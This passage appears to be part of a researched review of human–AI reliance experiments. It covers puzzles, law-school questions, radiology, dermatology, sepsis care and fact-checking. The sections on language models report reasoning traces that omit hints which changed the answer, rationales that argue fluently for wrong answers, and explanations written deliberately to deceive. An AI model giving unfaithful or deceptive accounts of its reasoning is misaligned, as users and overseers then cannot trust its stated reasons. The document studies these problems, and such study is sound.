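| Verifiability | it contains what people need to establish whether the answer is right | more mistakes caught with explanations that cannot settle the answer |
| Overload | it is brief, or draws attention to what is unusual | most mistakes caught with the longest explanation |
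| Competence and responsibility | it does not make the AI seem more capable or more responsible | more trust in the AI together with more mistakes caught |

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested several kinds of explanation on visual puzzles and verbal logic questions. Comparing the two kinds of task gives a rough test of these four accounts, although they did not design their experiments for that purpose.

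### Visual puzzles

Twenty-seven people solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw either a written rationale or a heatmap. They could change their answer each time.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

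The AI's answer made people more accurate, but the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. Every group that looked at the puzzle a third time also saw an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence might have come from the extra look.

A second experiment gave each kind of help to a separate group of 20 people. Each person tried ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. People without an AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the groups with an AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. There were no significant differences between the kinds of help.

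The groups differed more in error recovery, which means reaching the right answer despite wrong advice from the AI. People who saw written rationales recovered from 16.2% of wrong recommendations (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The differences across the four groups with AI help were not quite statistically significant (p = .055).

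Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, wrote the rationales, while a different model, DCNet, produced the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues also chose a separate set of puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so the people who saw rationales may have had harder puzzles when the AI was wrong. To recover from wrong advice, they had to solve the puzzle as well as doubt the advice, and people working alone could solve only about a quarter of the puzzles.

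### Logic questions

The results differed for questions from a law-school admission test, which 80 people answered in four groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 produced the AI's answers, written rationales and probabilities, and the answers were again right 60% of the time. A separate group saw explanations by human experts, which Cohen and colleagues took from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

| Help in addition to the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed right advice | Error recovery |
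|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the language model's rationales were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only group to do better than the AI alone. They followed right advice more often and recovered from wrong advice more often, though they still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes. No group worked without an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether their 72.5% accuracy was also higher than people would achieve alone, as synergy would require.

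The evidence on error recovery is less reliable than the evidence on accuracy. The paper reports the same test result for both, to three decimal places, probably because somebody copied one result by mistake.

### How the accounts fare

The effort account fits both tasks reasonably well. People who read a rationale for a visual puzzle have to match its words to shapes, much as they had to match written directions to the mazes, while a rationale for a logic question is in the same form as the question. The account fits the probabilities less well, because they take almost no effort to read but did not improve accuracy on the logic questions.

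The probabilities may have failed because they gave people nothing to verify. They were also a poor guide to the AI's mistakes. An earlier version of the paper reports that ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability, whether that answer was right or wrong.

The success of the rationales is harder for Fok and Weld to explain. They had classed the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' law-school task, which used the same kind of question, as explanations that do not allow verification. The rationales may have worked because ChatGPT-5 wrote a sentence or two about each of the four options, whereas Bansal and colleagues showed arguments for only one or two. Fok and Weld had predicted that such a difference could matter. They argued that if an AI identifies the nearest of three exits, a route to that exit will not help much, but routes to all three will let people compare.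 This reading makes the result fit their account, but only after the fact. Researchers need a way to decide in advance whether an explanation allows verification, because otherwise the account can be made to fit almost any result.

The same feature makes the two tasks harder to compare. The rationales for the puzzles argued only for the AI's choice, so those for the logic questions may have worked better because they covered every option, rather than because the task was verbal.

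Information overload alone does not explain the results on the logic questions, where people did best with text about all four options. Extra detail may still do harm when it has little to do with the error, as with the apartment formula.

The results fit the competence account least well. On the logic questions, people who saw ChatGPT-5's rationales trusted the AI most (an average of 4.45 out of 5), though the differences in trust were not significant, and they also recovered from the most mistakes. On the puzzles, people trusted the AI more with probabilities (4.54) than with rationales (3.95), yet error recovery was also higher with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues did not measure whether people held the AI responsible, so their experiments do not test that part of the account.

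The earlier version of the paper drew a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. It described a "persuasion paradox", in which written explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. The revised version states that the differences between kinds of help on the puzzles were not significant, and concludes that no single kind works best for every task. This conclusion is closer to the evidence, because accuracy on the puzzles fell by only one percentage point after people saw an explanation, and on the logic questions the most persuasive explanations also led to the best decisions.

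## How do doctors and other professionals use explanations?

Wrong AI advice also misleads trained doctors, even though they know more about the task than the online participants in most of these experiments and can judge whether a reason makes medical sense. Explanations have done little to prevent this. At work, professionals often check AI advice against other evidence, such as the scan itself or a bedside test, whether or not the advice comes with reasons.

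### Biased advice in a hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a Michigan experiment with chest X-rays that tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that an AI has learned a bad shortcut. In the experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the cause of respiratory failure in written cases.

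The 457 clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, with an accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six with an AI's ratings. For three of the six, the ratings came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high rating for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the ratings, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

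| Source of the ratings | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

All four changes are relative to the 73.0% baseline. The 11.3-point loss is for clinicians who saw no heatmaps. Those who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (2.2 if calculated from the rounded figures in the table), but the difference was not significant.

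Clinicians who ignored every biased rating would have returned to about 73% accuracy, so heatmaps could be expected to help them regain at most about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement with heatmaps runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect, or they may have restored more than half of the lost accuracy. The experiment provides stronger evidence against a full restoration than against a modest improvement.

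The evidence that heatmaps helped with the standard model is also weak. The gain was 1.5 points larger with heatmaps, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.5 to 5.2 without them and 2.0 to 6.9 with them).

These clinicians were not radiologists, and some may not have known how to interpret colour over the bones. A specialist might more easily recognise that the bones are irrelevant to pneumonia.

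### Radiologists and quick agreement

Specialists can still be misled by wrong AI advice. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two. The researchers chose at random which X-rays came with wrong advice, so the same X-ray had right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others.

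Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supported the AI's diagnosis. The others saw what the researchers called global explanations, which placed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. This is closer to showing similar past cases than to explaining how a system works in general.

| | Local explanations | Global explanations |
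|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of explanation was significant only when the advice was right. Whether the advice was right had a much larger effect. For both groups together, accuracy was about 89% with right advice and 25% with wrong advice. Radiologists made up three-fifths of the participants, so their accuracy with wrong advice was at most about 42%, even if everyone else got all of those cases wrong.

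The researchers also measured what they called "reliance without verification". They calculated how closely a physician's final diagnosis matched the advice and divided this by the seconds the physician spent on the advice. A physician who fully accepted the advice after five seconds would score 20% per second, compared with 2% for one who took 50 seconds. Quick rejections gave large negative scores. Local explanations led to higher scores than global ones, whether the advice was right or wrong.

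A physician with a high score may still have checked the advice. The physicians looked at the X-ray before they saw the advice, so some may have agreed quickly because they had reached the same diagnosis. A local explanation, which draws a box on the X-ray, also takes less time to check than a second X-ray. But quick agreement did not show that physicians had checked the advice well, because it was also more common with local explanations when the advice was wrong.

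Every physician in this experiment saw an explanation, so the results cannot show whether either kind was better than none. Because three radiologists made the explanations by hand, the boxes could not reveal any flaw in a real AI's reasoning.

### Skin cancer and explanations in doctors' own terms

Researchers in Heidelberg built a more specific alternative to heatmaps for an AI system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. The system names features that dermatologists already look for, such as grey patterns or white lines, and outlines them on the image.

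Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested it with 116 clinicians in three phases. The clinicians worked alone, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with explanations as well. Their accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the AI's diagnoses. It was 73.2% with explanations, not a significant further gain. (These figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for melanomas and for moles.)

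The explanations had a much clearer effect on clinicians' attitudes than on their accuracy, which did not noticeably improve. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12%, and their trust in the AI's diagnoses by about 18%. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance.

The next experiment was more favourable to explanations. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each with the AI's answers alone, and later the same images with explanations. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the previous one, but it amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four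 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The researchers offer several reasons for the better result. The new version of the AI was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the old version showed all of them. The dermatologists also had less to do, because they no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image.

Another possible reason is that dermatologists saw each image twice, always with the explanation the second time. The second look might have improved some diagnoses even without an explanation. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But someone who doesn't remember an image can still benefit from practice at the task, and the experiment had no group that saw the AI's answers alone both times.

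The 2025 experiment also recorded where the dermatologists looked, using webcams for 51 of them and a dedicated eye-tracker for the other 25. The researchers counted fixations, the short pauses during which the eye takes in detail.

| | Fixations when the dermatologist agreed with the AI | Fixations when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Answer and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

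As in the experiment on university drop-outs, people spent less effort on cases where they agreed with the AI. Chanda and colleagues suggest that disagreement made the dermatologists look harder. But the dermatologists gave their diagnosis only after seeing the AI's, so looking harder may instead have given them a reason to disagree. For images that the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the phases with and without explanations, so the eye-tracking gives no sign that the explanations prompted a closer look when it was most needed.

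### Step-by-step rationales for radiologists

Written rationales produced the largest benefit in these experiments. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, an older language model. Of these three, one saw the standard output, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the last saw a step-by-step explanation of how the model reached one diagnosis.

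| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The 12.2 points include the effect of the advice itself. The advantage of the rationales over the standard output was 7.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

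Even this comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients when it wrote out its steps and about 15 when it gave the standard output. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points if everyone who saw it solved that case and no one would have otherwise, but it probably accounts for less.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. Rationales still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. For those patients, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with rationales, 95.8% with the five diagnoses and 89.6% with the standard output. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second check also removes the patients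 for whom AI help made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, which makes a real benefit harder to detect.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors. The last column of the table does not support this, because radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with a rationale as with the standard output. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses more often with a rationale (91% to 94% of the time) than with the standard output (81% to 90%).

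The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when its first suggestion was wrong, although the format should have suited doctors, who routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. None of the groups did better than GPT-4 alone, so the experiment did not find human–AI synergy.

### Does more experience help?

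Results are inconsistent on whether more experienced clinicians gain more from explanations. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, clinicians who used dermoscopy (examination of the skin with a special magnifier) more often tended to gain more, though the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely used it were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's answers, and their accuracy fell most when explanations were added. The 2025 experiment found no such pattern (a correlation of −0.08), but it measured years in dermatology rather than how often clinicians used dermoscopy, and a dermatologist can have twenty years of experience with little dermoscopy practice.

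In the chest X-ray experiment with 220 physicians, the effect of expertise depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. Whether the advice was right also made more difference to how useful radiologists rated it. They seem to have judged its quality better than non-radiologists did, though they must still have made mistakes on most of the X-rays with wrong advice.

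More experience may also replace one kind of error with another. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice whether it was good or bad, while novices relied too much on bad advice. The experienced clinicians were less willing to accept advice, but not necessarily better at telling good advice from bad. The junior doctors who did worst with shuffled explanations of insulin doses fit the pattern for novices.

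A test that contains only wrong advice would therefore make a senior doctor who rejects nearly everything look safe.

### Many small experiments, few tests of safety

The experiments above are larger than most. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they were so small.

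| What the studies measured | Studies that measured it directly | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 |
| Whether explanations prevent uncritical acceptance of wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The review's 23 positive results for decisions make explanations look more useful than they are. One comes from an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw highlighted regions as an explanation. The review counts the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a benefit of explanations, but elsewhere reports that they added no significant benefit over the AI's answer alone.

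Only six studies directly tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Two found that explanations made matters worse, and clinicians in one of them went along with 86% of the mistakes deliberately included in the AI's advice. The two positive results both came from designs intended specifically to discourage uncritical agreement. One of these designs presented contrasting arguments, as in a court.

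Only one study in the review tested an AI with heatmaps during live emergency care. The 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, even though the AI was highly accurate. Ud Din and colleagues weigh this result against those of experiments with written cases, which require doctors to respond to AI advice that they could ignore on a shift.

### Radiologists who had to find their own reasons

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied what professionals do with AI advice by watching 40 radiologists work at a large US teaching hospital. They spent more than 500 hours there over ten months and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for assessing the age of children's bones.

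Radiologists in three departments used AI tools that gave results without reasons. The lung and breast tools marked suspicious places on the scan, and the bone tool filled in an age. One breast radiologist described the tool's message as "This is weird; what do you want to do with it?" Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In all three departments, the result differed from their opinion in most cases, and they became less certain because they could not tell why.

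Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results. When the AI marked a spot they had not noticed, they went back to the scan, zoomed in, changed the contrast, scrolled through the neighbouring slices to see whether the spot was part of a blood vessel, and compared it with the patient's older scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another put a case aside and phoned a technician because the AI's results had failed to load.

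The breast radiologists usually looked briefly at each area the tool marked, then dismissed the mark. They saw more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. Many considered the tool a waste of time because it marked so much harmless tissue. The bone radiologists did not investigate the AI's results in depth either, and often wondered aloud which bones it had used.

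The difference between the lung and breast departments fits the idea that people use advice they can verify. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a small nodule among hundreds of similar white spots. A mark showed them where to look, and the scan usually had enough detail for them to decide what was there. For breast radiologists, deciding whether an abnormality was cancerous was harder than finding it, and a mark on the image did not help them decide. They also had less time and fewer views of the tissue.

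The lung radiologists, then, used the scan in place of an explanation. This took extra work, but it let them check the answer itself.

Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell which department made better use of its AI. The hospital rarely learned what happened to patients in the long run, so the breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool with many false alarms. In one case, though, a radiologist worried about a spot that the tool had not marked, and a week later, after more scans, a colleague judged it harmless. If the first radiologist had trusted the AI, the patient might have avoided the extra tests.

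### Sepsis treatment and partial agreement

Treatment advice is harder to judge than a diagnosis because there may be no known right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians responded to an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI had learned from past patients' records which doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) were associated with survival. The clinicians thought aloud on a video call as they made decisions about four real patients from a database. This method is closer to an experiment with written cases than to observation at work, but it reveals more about people's reasons than counting right answers does.

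Clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the second they saw a recommendation, for the third they also saw the factors behind it, and for the fourth they saw a ranking of alternative treatments. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it listed the factors than when it gave only a recommendation. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice.

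The researchers found four patterns in what the clinicians said and did:

- Seven ignored the AI in every decision.
- Twelve "negotiated", accepting some parts of its advice and rejecting or postponing others.
- Three either followed it completely or decided for themselves, depending on how sure they were.
- Two accepted at least part of the advice every time.

When an AI recommends both fluids and vasopressors, a clinician might give the fluids but wait an hour or two to see whether the vasopressors are still necessary. Most measures of reliance would count this as a rejection, although the AI influenced the decision.

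Some clinicians rejected advice because of the explanation. One could not see why a low level of urea in the blood would be a reason to give fluids. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended a treatment for each group. The confusion arose partly because the explanation listed only the factors that put the patient in a particular group, when the clinicians wanted to know why the treatment was best for that group.

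The clinicians relied on other evidence instead. Eleven said they would go to the bedside for more information, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluids would help. They considered these tests more reliable than any data the AI had. Eight expected the AI to follow the treatment guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors, and five judged it by what they would normally do. One clinician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI," when it recommended vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate.

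Checking the AI's advice against guidelines and personal habits is weaker than checking it with a bedside test. If the AI has found a treatment that works better than standard practice, a clinician who accepts only familiar advice will reject the AI's advice in the cases where it could have helped. The researchers deliberately chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with common practice, and nobody knows which was right.

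### When the organisation shapes the decision

Outside medicine, social workers use AI to help assess whether children are at risk. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of one child-welfare agency, found that problems in the wider system largely determined how workers made decisions. It argues that researchers have to spend time in such agencies to learn how AI fits in with organisational pressure, short deadlines and scarce resources. It also criticises the field for relying on isolated tasks in laboratories and on online platforms.

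The breast radiologists worked under similar pressure. Better explanations might have saved them some time, but they would still have had to read one for every patient.

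## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model can easily write a fluent rationale for almost any answer on almost any subject. Older methods couldn't, so Bansal and colleagues used arguments written by people for their law-school questions.

A language model can argue for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to a factual question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph for each, arguing, for example, both that Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population and that it does not.

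Kim and colleagues point out that a language model's rationale gives reasons why the answer is supposed to be correct, which may have little to do with why the model gave it. The rationale can still be useful if it contains facts that people can check.

### Reasons that leave out the real cause

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are complete by planting a hint in a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version of this test in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an extra sentence in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is not the model's original answer. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a full account of its reasons would mention the professor.

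Cornish and Rogers gave hints on 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes a reasoning trace before its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, so someone reading the traces would almost never have learned that it had received useful help.

In a hospital, a model might likewise take its diagnosis from a referral letter that already mentions suspected pneumonia, then write a rationale about the cloudy area in the lung. A doctor could mistake the result for an independent second opinion.

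Other researchers have changed the trace itself, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake into a step. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered steps probably did not determine it. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which models trained to reason step by step were substantially more faithful than similar models without that training, but the comparison covered only one kind of hint.

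The hint test is imperfect because a mention does not prove influence. A model may mention a hint only when checking its finished answer against it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, it might leave out the professor but accurately record other steps that mattered. But a doctor who wants to know whether a diagnosis is independent of the referral letter still needs the trace to mention any influence the letter had.

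### Longer text makes people more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the probability the model assigned to its answer.

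For 179 of these people, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing.

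Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording regardless of whether the answer was right, so an answer with "I am sure" was no more likely to be correct. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. In those cases, people were better at judging which of the model's answers were right. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, though, because most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people overrode the model, they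 were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links to sources separately. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. During the task, nobody learned which answers were right.

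| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the model's answer followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases.

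Links had opposite effects on right and wrong answers, as an explanation should. Across both kinds of answer, people were right 52.6% of the time with links alone, 51.5% with links and an explanation, and 47.7% with an explanation alone.

Most people never opened a link (189 of 308). When the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer in 37% of cases where they opened a link, 24% where they had links but opened none, and 20% where they had no links. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links themselves may explain only part of this difference. The links were also unusually good, leading to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, whereas chatbots have sometimes invented their sources. Several participants said that just having links made an answer more credible, which would help wrong answers as much as right ones.

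Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Only three of the 12 questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

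Unlike a heatmap, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people each answer three questions with ChatGPT, then answer them again while asking it to explain step by step, provide sources or say why it might be wrong. The second answer matched the first in 44 of 47 cases. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Sources were more useful than further discussion. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources.

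### A rationale or the evidence itself

People can also read the evidence without an AI's account of it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge the truth of claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. GPT-3.5 used ten Wikipedia passages about each claim to produce a verdict and a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

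| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| AI's verdict and rationale | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minutes |
| Verdict, rationale and passages | 87% | 43% | 2.7 minutes |

People without help were right on 61% of the claims the AI got right and 49% of those it got wrong. People who were given a wrong rationale did worse than those without help.

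People were about as accurate overall with rationales (74%) as with passages (73%), and they spent a minute and a half less on each claim. On these figures, rationales give better results than passages when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would reach about 84% accuracy with rationales and 78% with passages. Today's models are much more accurate than GPT-3.5, which strengthens the case for rationales on average, but people would still accept most of the AI's remaining mistakes.

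The experiment cannot show how much of the over-reliance came from the AI's reasons, because the people who saw only passages saw neither the reasons nor the AI's verdict. Each group also had only 16 people. Showing passages alongside the reasons did not significantly improve accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Readers without the passages most often caught a wrong rationale because it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, the AI said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and been buried in the Bronx. Readers who also had the passages mostly used them to catch mistakes (64%).

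Si and colleagues also tried showing people one argument for the claim and one against it, without a verdict. Accuracy rose to 56% on the claims where the ordinary rationale was wrong but fell to 73% where it was right, because the model could often make the wrong side convincing. In one case it changed a baseball manager's rank in the record books from fifth to third.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight claims with the help of an AI system. For each claim, people saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and they could open two pieces of evidence on the same screen. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

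| | No explanation | Rationale for the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not significant. People in all three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and 64% opened both pieces of evidence for every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where the links led to other websites, people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases.

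People partly used the explanations in place of the evidence. Among those given an explanation, 55% to 57% opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. People with explanations did not use the AI's wrong verdicts significantly more often, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence, which made it easier to compare an explanation with its evidence. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

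This result is more encouraging than Si and colleagues' result, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Warren and colleagues let participants choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas Si and colleagues made people decide whether each claim was true. Warren and colleagues also gave everyone access to the evidence, so they could not test whether it reduced over-reliance. They told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable but not where it came from. Some participants trusted the evidence more when it contained statistics, much as people in the robot experiment were impressed by unexplained numbers.

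### Rationales written to mislead

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, examined what happens when someone uses a language model to mislead people on purpose. In their experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, calling a false headline true or a true one false. Some people saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model.

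An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that deceptive verdicts misled people even without reasons. Adding reasons raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues found that deceptive rationales changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may partly reflect the rating scale. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can raise the rating by only one point after an honest rationale but lower it by three after a deceptive one.

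Danry and colleagues called a rationale logically valid if its verdict had to be right whenever its reasons were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive rationale was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, invalid logic did not significantly reduce the loss of belief caused by deceptive rationales.

The researchers measured critical thinking with three puzzles that test whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind. Participants who scored higher were not significantly harder to mislead. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline with a deceptive rationale. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, but they did not test whether this works.

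The 2024 version also covers trivia, but mislabels at least one item. It labels the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the correction that it is bright orange as deceptive, although these recorders are orange. The main results do not depend on this item.

### Finding a planted mistake in a reasoning trace

Step-by-step rationales helped radiologists more than other formats did, and rationales that discussed every option helped people with logic questions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to find the faulty step in the reasoning, a task that neither of those experiments included. They recruited the participants through announcements in university classes.

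GPT-5 solved arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in six formats. The researchers kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in every format, so that no format would look better just because its answer was right. They planted one mistake in each of 42 traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Each participant looked for mistakes in all six traces for one problem, only some of which had a planted mistake. They could pick a step, answer "No error" or say they couldn't tell.

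| Format | False alarms in correct traces | Planted mistakes located | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common result of five attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, followed by the solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
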